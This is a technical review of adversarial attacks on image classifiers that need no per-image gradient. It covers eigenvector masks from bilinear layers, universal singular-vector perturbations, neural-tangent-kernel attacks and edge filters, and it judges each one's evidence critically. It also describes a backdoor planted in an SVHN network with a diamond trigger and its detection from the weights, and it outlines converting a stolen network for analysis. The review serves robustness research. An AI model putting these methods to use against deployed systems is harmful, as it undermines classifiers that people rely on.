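Pearce and colleagues tested masks for the digit 3 on two networks, each with an embedding, one bilinear layer and a final layer. They trained one network with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15 added to the images, and the other without noise. They averaged the results over masks from the top three eigenvectors. As a baseline, they randomly shuffled each mask's pixels, which keeps the mask's size in every norm but destroys the pattern.

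On the noise-trained network, the masks lowered accuracy much more than the shuffled versions did, and the network output 3 more often. The text gives no perturbation budget and no accuracies for either network, so the size of the difference can only be read off a plot. An appendix shows more masks, including some for a network trained with noise of 0.3, but only as figures. The experiment is good evidence that the arrangement of the pixels in the mask matters, but it doesn't provide a robust accuracy to compare with other attacks.

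Shuffled masks are also an easy baseline to beat, because they behave much like random noise. A harder test would be to add the plain eigenvector, or an average image of a 3, scaled to the same length. If the mask did better than both, that would justify the extra computation needed for the pseudoinverse.

Noise of standard deviation 0.15 has an L2 length of about 4.2 over a whole MNIST image, but it typically moves the image by only 0.15 along any one direction, including the direction of a mask. This makes the noise-trained network's vulnerability less surprising.

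For the network trained without noise, the mask was confined to pixels near the border that are active in fewer than 1% of the images. The eigenvectors of such networks have large values at those pixels. *Weight-based Decomposition* suggests that these values come from overfitting to a few unusual images. In that paper's networks, adding noise to the input of every layer removed the border values and raised accuracy on held-out images from 98.05% to 98.34%.

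The border mask again did more damage than its shuffled version. It is the more convincing of the two attacks in one respect, because marks at the edge of the picture are unlikely to change which digit a person sees. But it isn't strictly an attack from the weights alone, because to find the rarely active pixels an attacker needs some images, or at least the knowledge that MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame.

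Ilyas and others proposed in 2019 that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that help predict the class in ordinary data but that a small change can reverse or imitate. Pearce and colleagues see the masks as a small-scale case of this idea. The border pixels seem to fit it poorly, because a pattern that the network learned from a handful of odd images may not help predict the class of new images.

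### Solving for the smallest change

An attacker who has one image as well as the weights can compute a better attack than a mask. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) shows how to find the point nearest the image, in L2 distance, at which the decision changes, when every logit is a polynomial in the input. This method falls between attacks computed from weights and attacks computed from gradients, because it uses the image but solves equations instead of taking steps along a gradient.

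At the nearest point x′ on the boundary between two classes, the margin is zero and the line from the image x to x′ is perpendicular to the boundary. For an image with n values, these conditions give n + 1 polynomial equations in n + 1 unknowns. Alexandr and colleagues start from a simpler system with known solutions, deform it into the one they want, and track every solution as it changes. This method is guaranteed to find all the isolated solutions, so the closest real one gives the exact distance. They also prove that the other classes can be ignored while working on a pair, as long as one then takes the smallest distance over all pairs. The result is the best possible L2 attack, and it is also a certificate because no smaller change can alter the prediction.

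For a single bilinear layer without biases, the problem reduces to one unknown. Let Q be the interaction matrix of the margin, written in terms of the pixels, with eigenvalues λᵢ. The perpendicularity condition is x′ − x + 2μQx′ = 0 for some number μ. Measured along the eigenvectors, each coordinate of the answer is

x′ᵢ = xᵢ / (1 + 2μλᵢ),

unless a denominator is zero, which needs separate treatment. Substituting these into the condition that the margin is zero, Σ λᵢx′ᵢ² = 0, leaves an equation in μ alone.

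Suppose the margin is x₁² − x₂² and the image is (2, 1), so the margin is 3. The eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and the candidates for the nearest boundary point have coordinates 2/(1 + 2μ) and 1/(1 − 2μ). The margin is zero at two values of μ. The first, μ = 1/6, gives the point (1.5, 1.5), which is about 0.71 from the image. The second, μ = 1.5, gives (0.5, −0.5), which is about 2.1 away. A solver that stopped at the second point would overstate the robustness by a factor of three.

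The calculation ignores the valid range of pixel values, so the nearest point may not be a valid image. Even then, its distance is a lower bound on the change an attacker needs. For deeper networks, the general method probably takes too much computation to use on ordinary images, because the known upper bound on the number of solutions grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### More layers, and convolutions

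With L bilinear layers, each logit is a polynomial of degree 2ᴸ in the pixels, so two layers give degree four. A table of all the coefficients soon becomes too large to store. For two layers on MNIST, with the constant 1 appended to the pixels, it would have 785⁴ entries for each class, or about 380 billion.

*Weight-based Decomposition* instead works backwards from the last layer. It decomposes that layer for a chosen class, then treats each resulting eigenvector as an output direction for the layer before it and decomposes again. The number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth. With 300 dimensions, each class has up to 300 eigenvectors for one layer, 90,000 for two and 27 million for three. According to the paper, the full decomposition is unlikely to be useful by itself for very large models.

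It may be possible to prune most of the tree. In their two-layer MNIST network, the last layer typically had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue for each digit. For the digit 6, tracing the positive one back to the pixels gave sharp strokes of a 6, which raise the logit. Tracing the negative one back gave, among other patterns, vague shapes of a 6, which lower it. The paper suggests that the vague shapes help the network reject other digits that look a bit like a 6. If so, a crude 6-like mask could work against the attacker, who would need to activate the sharp strokes without the vague shapes. The pseudoinverse might separate them, but the paper does not try to build such a mask.

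Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoid the tree by decomposing all the layers together. The computation their method needs grows linearly with the number of layers, but with the fourth power of the width. In a three-layer network that classifies greyscale photographs of house-number digits from the SVHN dataset with about 85% accuracy, they could remove about 70% of the hidden dimensions without losing accuracy.

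The first two layers were almost linear, since interactions with the appended constant made up about 90% of the size of their interaction matrices. This let Dooms and colleagues trace the top eigenvector for each digit back to the pixels, where it looked like the digit. The mask recipe starts from a set of such pixel patterns, so an attack on a network like this looks feasible. Dooms and colleagues did not construct one, and an attack that relied on this near-linearity would weaken wherever the early layers were less linear.

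Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) uses convolutional networks that multiply the outputs of two filters together. The interaction matrix then covers a single patch of the image, so for 3 by 3 filters on a colour image it has only 27 rows and columns. Its eigenvectors are also filters, called eigenfilters. The networks were agents trained to play simple video games, and one could still solve mazes at full performance with only two eigenfilters per channel.

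Oozeer and colleagues did not make adversarial patterns either. Adapting the mask recipe would require allowing for neighbouring patches that share pixels, because a change meant to activate a filter at one position also changes its activation at nearby positions. The pseudoinverse would have to cover all the affected positions at once.

Choosing an output direction also becomes harder with depth. In a shallow network, the last layer supplies one direction per class. To study a middle layer of a deep network, an analyst needs to know which of its output directions are meaningful. Pearce and colleagues found such directions in language models with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained on the model's internal activations. Training them requires running the model on data, so an attack built this way would no longer use the weights alone. Pearce and colleagues also warn that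 an eigenvector may not represent a single concept, particularly when many eigenvalues are large.

Weights can also reveal a vulnerability that testing on ordinary images misses. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use the weights of two bilinear networks to compute how similar the networks are, in effect averaging over all Gaussian random inputs. To test this method, they planted a backdoor in an SVHN network by stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelling those images as 9. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images was 81%.

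Each method's score was how much more similar it found saved versions of the network from the same period, before or after the backdoor, than versions from different periods. Comparing outputs on clean images scored 0.09. Comparing weights scored 0.24, or 0.43 using only the weights for the digit 9. The weight comparison therefore detected the change and pointed to the right class, but it did not reconstruct the diamond, and it needed versions of the network from before the attack.

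These methods work only on networks with polynomial layers, which few people deploy. The loss in accuracy from using such layers seems modest. The bilinear networks of Dooms and colleagues were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate on SVHN than ReLU networks of the same depth. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes an activation function meant to close the performance gap with gated units while keeping the useful structure in the weights. But *Tensor Methods for Language Models* reports that ordinary gated layers remain the default in deployed language models, and concludes that anyone who wants a bilinear model must train it from scratch.

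An attacker could in principle convert a stolen network with gated layers into a bilinear one by removing the activation function from those layers during further training, then analyse the bilinear copy. Pearce and colleagues did this conversion gradually on TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, during 400 million tokens of further training. Its loss ended only about 0.05 higher than that of a copy they trained further without the change. The bilinear copy has different weights and computes a slightly different function, so an attack computed from it would still have to transfer to the original.

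## Attacks from layer derivatives, training data or a fixed filter

Attacks on networks without polynomial layers can also avoid computing a new gradient for each image. An attacker can take derivatives on a few sample images and reuse the result on all the others, use the training data without the trained network, or apply an ordinary image filter.

### Disturbing a hidden layer

A universal perturbation is one fixed change that causes errors on many images. Researchers usually score it by its fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes when they add the perturbation. This measure needs no labels, but it is not an error rate because it also counts images the network already misclassified. Moosavi-Dezfooli and others showed in 2016 that universal perturbations exist for standard ImageNet networks, but their method needed roughly 3,000 images to reach a fooling rate of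 about 60%.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, needed far fewer. They pick a hidden layer and look for the change that disturbs its output most, on the theory that a large disturbance there will carry through to the prediction. The method uses the layer's Jacobian J(x), a matrix whose entries are the rates at which each of the layer's outputs changes with each pixel value. A small change δ to the image x moves the layer's outputs by about J(x)δ. For sample images x₁ to x_b, the attacker therefore tries to

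maximise Σⱼ ‖J(xⱼ)δ‖_q^q subject to ‖δ‖_∞ = ε,

where ‖v‖_q^q is the sum of the absolute entries of v, each raised to the power q. Stacking the Jacobians on top of each other gives one tall matrix A, and the sum becomes ‖Aδ‖_q^q. The best δ is a generalised singular vector of A. (With q = 2 and an L2 limit on δ, it would be the ordinary leading singular vector.)

The matrix A is far too big to store. For 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19, a standard image classifier, it has about 7.7 trillion entries and would fill roughly 30 terabytes. But the attacker only needs to multiply vectors by A and by its transpose, which automatic differentiation can do without ever forming the matrix. The power method starts from a random δ and repeats four steps:

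1. Compute v = Aδ, the approximate change in the layer's outputs on all the sample images.
2. Replace each entry of v with its sign times its absolute value to the power q − 1.
3. Multiply the result by Aᵀ, which takes one backward pass per image.
4. Keep only the signs and multiply them by ε to get the new δ.

As in FGSM, nearly every pixel value moves by the full budget. Khrulkov and Oseledets point out that FGSM is a special case of this method. With a single image, and the loss in place of the layer's outputs, A has one row, the gradient, and the method returns the gradient's signs or their opposites. The objective is the same for δ and −δ, so an attacker should try both.

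The power method can also stop at a poor answer. Suppose there are two pixels, two sample images and a layer with one output, whose Jacobians at the two images are (2, 1) and (1, −3), with q = 2 and ε = 1. If δ starts at (1, 1), then Aδ is (3, −2), and multiplying by Aᵀ gives (4, 9). The signs are (1, 1) again, so the method stops with an objective of 9 + 4 = 13. If δ starts at (1, −1), the method also stops there, but with an objective of 1 + 16 = 17. Running it from several starting points reduces this risk and takes little compute.

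With 64 images, q = 10 and a budget of 10/255, the best fooling rates on 50,000 ImageNet photographs were 60% for VGG-19, 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet50. On VGG-19, using only 16 images gave a rate of 56%, and lowering q to 5 raised the rate to about 63%. Computing a perturbation that fooled VGG-19 about 60% of the time took around a minute on one graphics card. The earlier method reached about 20% with 128 images and ten minutes.

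These rates somewhat overstate the attack's strength. The budget is two and a half times the 4/255 now common for ImageNet. Khrulkov and Oseledets also tried several layers and measured each one on the same 50,000 photographs, whereas an attacker with only 64 images would have to guess which layer to use. On VGG-19, the layers they list ranged from 33% to 60%. The singular value, which measures how strongly δ disturbs the layer, is a poor guide to the best layer. On VGG-16, the layer with the largest value gave 50% and the one with the smallest gave 52%. Layers near the input generally worked better, and their perturbations look like dense patterns of edges.

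### Changing only a few pixels

*Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) adapts the method to change only a small share of the pixels. After multiplying by Aᵀ, the algorithm keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. It starts by keeping many entries and gradually reduces the number, because cutting straight to the final number makes it more likely to settle on a bad set of entries.

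They fitted each perturbation on 256 images and let it change 5% of the pixels. They also reran the original dense attack on the same networks. On ResNet152, the fooling rate was 95%, compared with 36% for the dense attack. The corresponding rates were 89% and 34% on DenseNet161, 53% and 26% on a vision transformer, and 15% and 13% on EfficientNetB3.

But the two attacks had different budgets. The dense attack could move each value by at most 10/255, while the sparse one could move its chosen pixels across the whole range from black to white. Before clipping, the sparse perturbation is between three and six times as long in the L2 norm as the dense one, depending on whether a changed pixel means one colour value or all three. Kuvshinova and colleagues also found that, on four networks, the sparse attack had to change between 0.27% and 0.56% of pixels to match the dense one. At those fractions,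 the two perturbations have L2 lengths within about a factor of two of each other, so much of the sparse attack's advantage probably comes from its larger budget.

The attacker also needs more than 256 images. Kuvshinova and colleagues used another 5,000 to choose the layer, the value of q and the size of the changed patches, and the search took 765 GPU-hours for nine networks. The best q in their sparse attack was 1 every time, whereas Khrulkov and Oseledets found that larger values worked better on VGG-19, so an attacker can't rely on one paper's settings when attacking a different network.

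A related method uses the loss instead of a hidden layer. With q = 2 and an L2 limit, AᵀA is then the sum, over all samples, of each loss gradient multiplied by its own transpose, and the attack direction is the leading eigenvector of that matrix. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) computes a universal direction from a similar matrix, built from smoothed gradients, to attack neural networks that decode radio signals.

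An attacker can also build a universal perturbation without sample images. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) describes Fast Feature Fool as the first attack to do so. The attack over-saturates the network's features at several layers, which gives later layers misleading inputs. The attacker still needs the weights and has to run backward passes to find the perturbation.

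### Predicting a network from its training data

An attacker who has the training set but not the trained network would normally train a substitute and attack that. For very wide networks, the attacker can skip training the substitute, because a formula predicts what training will produce.

The formula relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Under the neural tangent kernel, two images are similar if adjusting the weights to change the network's output on one image also changes its output on the other. For a network f with weights w, it is

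Θ(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x′).

These are gradients with respect to the weights, as in training. In most networks the kernel changes as training moves the weights. In an extremely wide network with a small learning rate, each weight barely needs to move, and the kernel stays almost the same from start to finish. In the limit of infinite width, with a squared-error loss, the fully trained network's average prediction is

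f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ), where c = Θ(X, X)⁻¹Y.

Here X is the set of training images xᵢ, Θ(X, X) is the table of similarities between every pair of them, and Y lists their labels, +1 or −1. The prediction is an average because the random initial weights make individual networks differ slightly.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, turned this formula into an attack. They differentiate it with respect to the image and take one FGSM step:

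x′ = x − yε · sign(Σᵢ cᵢ ∇ₓΘ(x, xᵢ)),

where y is the true label. The coefficients cᵢ are the same for every image, so the attacker computes them once. The attack needs the architecture, the labelled training images and the image to be changed, but neither the trained weights nor a substitute network. A version of the formula also covers networks that stop training early, provided the attacker knows how long they trained.

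For the two-layer ReLU networks in their experiments, the kernel is simple:

Θ(x, x′) = (½ − θ/2π) x · x′,

where θ is the angle between the two images in radians. The bracket is the probability that a hidden unit with random weights is active on both images.

A two-pixel example shows the calculation. The training images are (1, 0) with label +1 and (0, 1) with label −1. They are at right angles, so their similarity is zero, and each has a similarity of ½ with itself. The coefficients are therefore 2 and −2. A new image (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of about 0.318 to the positive example and 0.211 to the negative one, so its score is about 0.21. The score rises with the first pixel and falls with the second. With a budget of 0.15, the attacker moves the image to (0.65, 0.75), which lowers the score to about −0.11 and flips the prediction.

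### How well the kernel attack works

Tsilivis and Kempe trained networks with 1,000 and 10,000 hidden units to separate cars from planes, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They trained only the first layer, with a learning rate of 0.01, for 100,000 passes over the data. At a budget of 8/255, the kernel attack eventually drove the networks' robust accuracy to 0%. FGSM attacks computed from the networks themselves reduced accuracy by a similar amount throughout training. The gradients from the kernel and from the networks pointed in very similar directions. Results on all ten MNIST digits at a budget of 0.3 were much the same.

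The agreement between the gradients is stronger evidence that the formula works than reaching 0% robust accuracy, since ordinary networks usually have almost none at these budgets. Networks trained from different random weights also had nearly identical gradients, which suggests that a substitute network would have worked about as well. If so, the formula's main advantage is that the attacker doesn't have to train one.

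The kernel can also help explain why the attack becomes more effective during training. The eigenvectors of Θ(X, X) split the prediction into features. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the features with the largest eigenvalues tend to survive small perturbations, while many with smaller eigenvalues help classify ordinary images but fail under attack. Training fits the features with the largest eigenvalues first. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) proves a consistent result for regression: very wide networks stopped early achieve the best possible rate of error under attack, whereas this error diverges for the minimum-norm function that fits the training data exactly.

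The conditions on width and learning rate are a serious restriction. When a network is trained in the usual way, with a larger learning rate, its kernel changes substantially during training. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the kernel of an ordinary convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 rotated a great deal early in training. A kernel computed before training would probably be a poor guide to such a network.

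The amount of computation also grows quickly with the size of the training set. The table of similarities has 100 million entries for 10,000 training images, but about 1.6 trillion for the 1.28 million images in ImageNet, and the attacker has to solve a system of equations of that size. Many architectures also have no simple kernel formula. For these, Tsilivis and Kempe suggest estimating the kernel from several randomly initialised networks, which requires backward passes again.

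*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) lists the attack as the only current one based on this kernel, apart from one that corrupts training data. The survey makes a stronger claim for the attack, describing it as almost equal to PGD and able to fool other types of model. But Tsilivis and Kempe compared it with single-step FGSM and tested it on networks with the architecture that the kernel describes.

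### When the data alone determines the perturbation

Under some conditions, an attacker may not need to predict the trained network, because every network that training could produce shares the same weakness. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks and a simple kind of data, without assuming that the kernel stays fixed.

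The data consists of k clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster centre μⱼ has length √d, any two centres are nearly at right angles, and every point in a cluster has the same label yⱼ, +1 or −1. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on a standard classification loss. Earlier theorems show that if the training loss gets low enough, the weights settle into a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for finding the smallest weights that give every training example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. Frei and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every network satisfying those conditions is accurate on new examples but easy to fool.

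The perturbation in their proof is

z = η Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ,

a scaled sum of the cluster centres, with the signs of their labels. The attacker subtracts z from an example labelled +1 and adds it to one labelled −1. This flips the prediction on nearly every new example. The perturbation doesn't depend on the trained weights, and the only thing it takes from the example is the sign of the label. The same z works on every network that gradient flow could reach, whatever its width.

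If both labels have a substantial share of the clusters, the length of z is at most a constant times √(d/k). Different clusters are about √d apart, so when there are many clusters, z is small compared with the distance between classes.

Comparing two classifiers shows why. Let d = 10,000 and k = 100, with the centres exactly at right angles and almost no spread around them. Each centre has length 100. A linear classifier with weights Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ/d gives each centre a score of +1 or −1. Moving against all 100 centres at once, by 1% of each, takes a step of length 10 and brings that score to zero. Frei and colleagues construct a network with one hidden unit per cluster, which is active only near its own centre. Each unit has weights 4μⱼ/d and a bias of −2, so the network's output on a centre is +2 or −2. Bringing that output to zero takes a step of about 50, because only one unit is active and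 moving against the other 99 centres has no effect.

So a robust network exists, but training doesn't produce it. Frei and colleagues show that trained ReLU networks, although non-linear, remain sensitive to all k directions at once, much as the linear classifier is. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir had earlier proved a similar result, but it covered attacks on the training examples themselves and required fewer training examples than dimensions.

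An attacker with enough labelled data could estimate the cluster centres and compute z directly. This may not work on photographs, because real images do not fall into tight clusters at right angles to one another, and the theorem gives the length of z only up to an unknown constant. The result is better treated as an explanation of why one perturbation can fool many separately trained networks than as a method for attacking them.

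### Filtering the image

In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) tried an attack that uses no information about the network or its training data. They had noticed that the maps used to explain a classifier's decisions often resemble the edges in the picture, and under some conditions are equivalent to the gradient. If edges roughly approximate the gradient, changing them might work somewhat like a gradient attack.

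The fixed version uses the Sobel filter, a standard edge detector. The filter slides two 3 by 3 grids of numbers over a greyscale copy of the image. One grid measures vertical changes in brightness and the other measures horizontal changes, and the filter combines the two measurements into an edge strength at each pixel. The attacker multiplies the edge strengths by a constant and subtracts them from all three colour channels, which darkens the edges. Adding them instead worked almost as well.

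Warnecke and Rieck tested this on 5,000 photographs and three ImageNet classifiers. For comparison, they darkened the images with random noise of the same overall size. The noise did better than the filter on VGG-13, equally well on ResNet-50 and slightly worse on Inception-V3. They note that noise changes every pixel while the filter leaves large areas nearly untouched. Even so, the experiment gives little reason to think the edges matter more than the size of the change.

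A filter fitted to the network did much better than the fixed one. Warnecke and Rieck started from random values and adjusted the filter by gradient descent to raise the classifier's loss on a set of sample images. On VGG-13, the fixed filter changed the prediction for 27% of images, while one fitted to 100 sample images changed it for 56%. With 1,000 sample images, fitted filters did about twice as well as the fixed one on ResNet-50 and three times as well on Inception-V3. Fitting the filter requires the weights and backward passes, but the attacker can then apply it to any image in a single operation.

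One of the fitted filters has a strongly negative centre, positive values beside it and negative corners. Its entries add up to nearly zero, so it leaves flat areas almost unchanged and acts on edges and fine texture. With a weaker 5 by 5 filter on ResNet-50, 39% of the successful attacks produced the same label, "window screen", out of a thousand possible classes.

The changes behind these success rates are large. Warnecke and Rieck compare the filters at a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 25/255 per value. That is more than six times the largest change possible under the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. Their paper also reports success rates inconsistently, giving 30% to 80% in the abstract and 45% to 94% for 3 by 3 filters in the introduction.

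Warnecke and Rieck offer their attack as a lower bound on the performance of untargeted attacks, meaning that a more elaborate attack should at least beat it. This makes it useful for checking a robustness test. If a gradient attack fools a network less often than a filter does with changes of the same size, the gradient attack is probably failing for some reason, such as gradient masking. The fixed filter is a very weak baseline, though, and a tester who has the weights should use a fitted filter.

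### What the attacker needs

In the table below, "sample images" means unlabelled images other than the one under attack. The first two rows cover the methods from the earlier sections, for comparison.

| Method | Trained weights | Sample images | Training set | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack (FGSM, PGD) | Yes | None | No | One per step, for every image |
| Mask from a bilinear layer | Yes | None | No | None |
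| Singular vector of a layer's Jacobian | Yes | 16 to 64, plus more to choose the layer | No | Only while computing the perturbation |
| Sparse singular vector | Yes | 256, plus 5,000 for tuning | No | Only while computing the perturbation |
| Fast Feature Fool | Yes | None | No | Only while computing the perturbation |
| Neural tangent kernel | No, but needs the architecture | None | Yes, with labels | None if the kernel has a formula |
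| Sum of cluster centres (theory only) | No | None | Cluster centres and labels, or data to estimate them | None |
| Fixed edge filter | No | None | No | None |
| Fitted filter | Yes | 100 to 3,000 | No | Only while fitting the filter |

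## Comparing weight-derived and gradient attacks on the same network

Someone with the weights of a bilinear network can attack it by adding a fixed mask built from its eigenvectors or by following the gradient at each image. Pearce and colleagues compared their masks only with shuffled copies, so their experiment doesn't show how much weaker a mask is than a gradient attack, or whether the two perturbations look alike. A tester has to run both attacks under the same conditions to find out.

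### What to hold fixed

Both attacks must run on the same network, because two networks that do equally well on ordinary images can differ greatly in how easy they are to fool. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an example in which each image contains either a vertical or a horizontal line, and the images with vertical lines are very slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier can separate the two kinds perfectly by total brightness, and a quadratic one can separate them by the direction of the line. When the images have four pixels, an L2 change of 0.1 fools the linear classifier, but fooling the quadratic one takes a change large enough to visibly alter the line's direction. If one attack were run on the linear classifier and another on the quadratic one, the difference in results would mostly come from the classifiers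 rather than the attacks.

The norm, the budget, the test images and the target class must also match, and each perturbation should use its whole budget. A mask's entries vary in size, so if an attacker shrinks the mask until its largest entry equals an L-infinity limit ε, most pixels change by much less than the limit allows. Replacing each entry with its sign times ε, as FGSM does with the gradient, avoids this problem.

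Cosine similarity, the usual measure of the angle between two perturbations, is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. When every entry of both perturbations is +ε or −ε, the cosine equals 2p − 1, where p is the share of pixels on which the signs agree.

A cosine between two attacks should be judged against the cosine between two random directions, which in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size. This is 0.036 for an MNIST image and 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image. A cosine of 0.2 between two attacks on CIFAR-10 would be far above chance, even though the angle between them is 78 degrees.

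Each attack should also be compared with random noise, but noise is easy to beat. For linear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues prove that random noise must be larger than the smallest adversarial change by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends this kind of result to classifiers whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the image. For MNIST, √d is 28, so a mask might need a change ten times as large as a gradient attack does and still do better than noise.

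### An example with two inputs

Suppose a network has two inputs and its margin is the quadratic score xᵀQx, with

Q = [[0, 2], [2, 0]],

so the score is 4x₁x₂. The attacker wants to make it positive. At x = (1, −0.5) the score is −2 and the gradient, 2Qx, is (−2, 4). The score is zero wherever either input is zero, so the nearest boundary point is (1, 0), at a distance of 0.5. Moving in a straight line along the gradient reaches the boundary after 0.559.

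The matrix Q has eigenvalues 2 and −2. Since only one eigenvalue is positive, the mask is its eigenvector, (1, 1)/√2. Moving along the mask reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.707.

At (−1, 0.5) the score is again −2, but the gradient has reversed to (2, −4). An attacker who recomputes the gradient again needs a perturbation of size 0.559. The same mask now needs a size of 1.414, or 0.707 with its sign reversed.

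| Input | Nearest boundary | Gradient direction | Mask | Mask with sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.559 | 0.707 | 1.414 |
| (−1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.559 | 1.414 | 0.707 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | Never crosses | 1.414 | 1.414 |

The gradient attack fails in the last row. At (1, −1) the gradient points straight at the origin, and a step along it can raise the score to zero but never above. Recomputing the gradient on the way doesn't help, because it keeps pointing along the same line. The mask crosses the boundary in either direction. A gradient attack that starts from a random nearby point would almost certainly avoid this failure, which is one reason to use random starts.

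At (1, −0.5) the cosine between the gradient and the mask is only 0.32, yet the mask needs a change only 26% longer. This is because the cosine compares the slopes at the starting point, and the score curves along the way. A move of length s raises the score by 4.47s − 1.6s² in the gradient direction and by 1.41s + 2s² along the mask. The gradient direction does better for small budgets, and the mask overtakes it at about s = 0.85. The result of a comparison at a single budget depends on the budget chosen, so it is better to report results over a range of budgets or the smallest change that works.

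### The gradient written in eigenvectors

The same comparison works for any quadratic score. If aᵢ = vᵢ · x is the overlap between the input and the i-th eigenvector, the score is Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ². The derivative of aᵢ² with respect to x is 2aᵢvᵢ, so

∇(xᵀQx) = 2Qx = 2 Σᵢ λᵢ aᵢ vᵢ.

The gradient is a sum of the eigenvectors vᵢ, each multiplied by twice its eigenvalue λᵢ and by its overlap aᵢ with the input. The network's weights determine the vᵢ and λᵢ, while the image affects only the aᵢ. For a single bilinear layer, the gradient attack therefore uses the same matrix as the mask, but also takes into account which eigenvectors the image already activates.

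At (1, −0.5), the overlaps are 0.354 with the positive eigenvector and 1.061 with the negative one. The positive eigenvector contributes (1, 1) to the gradient and the negative one contributes (−3, 3), which add up to (−2, 4). The negative eigenvector accounts for 90% of the gradient's squared length. Most of the gradient attack removes evidence against the target, which a mask built from positive eigenvectors does not do.

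The cosine between the gradient and the eigenvector vₖ is

λₖaₖ / √(Σᵢ λᵢ²aᵢ²).

It is close to 1 or −1 only if one eigenvector dominates the sum. This happens on most images when the network has a single large eigenvalue, but may not when it has several, and the best direction then changes with the image.

The gradient 2Qx is linear in x, so its average over any set of images equals the gradient at their average image. An attacker who has the weights and an average picture of, say, a 7 can therefore compute the best fixed perturbation for small budgets, including its sign, without running the network on any individual image. If the images are spread symmetrically around zero, the average gradient is zero, so no fixed perturbation helps on average to first order, although a large one can still work through the squared term.

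### Superposition and interference

In interpretability research, a "feature" is a property of the input that a network represents, such as fur or a curved edge. Researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space. A layer with n dimensions can have only n directions at right angles to each other, but it can have far more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a network represents more than n features in such a layer, so their directions overlap.

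The drawback is interference. When one feature is active, the layer also registers a little of every feature whose direction overlaps with it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn overlapping directions despite this interference when each feature is absent from most inputs. Few features are then active together, so the interference is usually small. An attacker can make it large by slightly activating many overlapping features at once, in combinations that ordinary data almost never contains.

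For example, suppose a network receives a number measuring the evidence for each of three classes but has only two dimensions to store them in. It stores and reads the classes along v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (1, −1)/√2. With evidence of (0.3, 0.6, 0), the correct answer is class 2, and its logit leads that of class 1 by 0.3. The change that most efficiently raises the logit of class 1 relative to that of class 2 is proportional to (1, −1, 1.41). Its largest component is evidence for class 3, because v₃ overlaps positively with v₁ and negatively with v₂. A change of length 0.15 gives (0.375, 0.525, 0.106), where the logits of classes 1 and 2 are tied. A slightly larger change in the same direction makes the network choose class 1, although class 2 still has the most evidence.

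If v₃ were (1, 1)/√2 instead, it would overlap equally with the other two, and the best change would leave the third input unchanged. Stevinson and colleagues use these two arrangements to show that the attack depends on how the directions are arranged as well as on the number of dimensions.

### A direct test on a synthetic task

Stevinson and colleagues compared a weight-derived perturbation with PGD on a task of this kind. Each input is a list of numbers divided into k blocks, one per class. In the simplest version, each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. The network is linear, with a compressing matrix W_e and a vector w_c for each class. Its accuracy was above 95%.

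In this task, a formula gives the correct class of every input, so the researchers could check that an attack had not changed the correct class.

The researchers ran L2 PGD with a budget of 0.2, using 50 steps and five restarts. They compared each successful perturbation with the closed-form optimum for raising class k over class j, which is proportional to W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j). They trained five networks of each size. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a cosine of 0.00 in every case.

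This agreement is much less surprising than the baseline makes it look. In a linear network, W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j) is the gradient of the margin, at every input. The gradient of cross-entropy, which the researchers used for training and PGD normally follows, is

Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ W_eᵀ(w_i − w_y),

where y is the true class and pᵢ is the probability the network gives to class i. This is a weighted sum of the closed-form directions for all the wrong classes. With two classes, PGD would have to follow the formula exactly, apart from any clipping to the valid range. With more classes, it departs from the formula as far as other wrong classes contribute, which may be why the cosine is lowest with 90. The experiment confirms that PGD works as it should on a linear network. A stricter baseline would have been the closed-form direction for a different wrong class.

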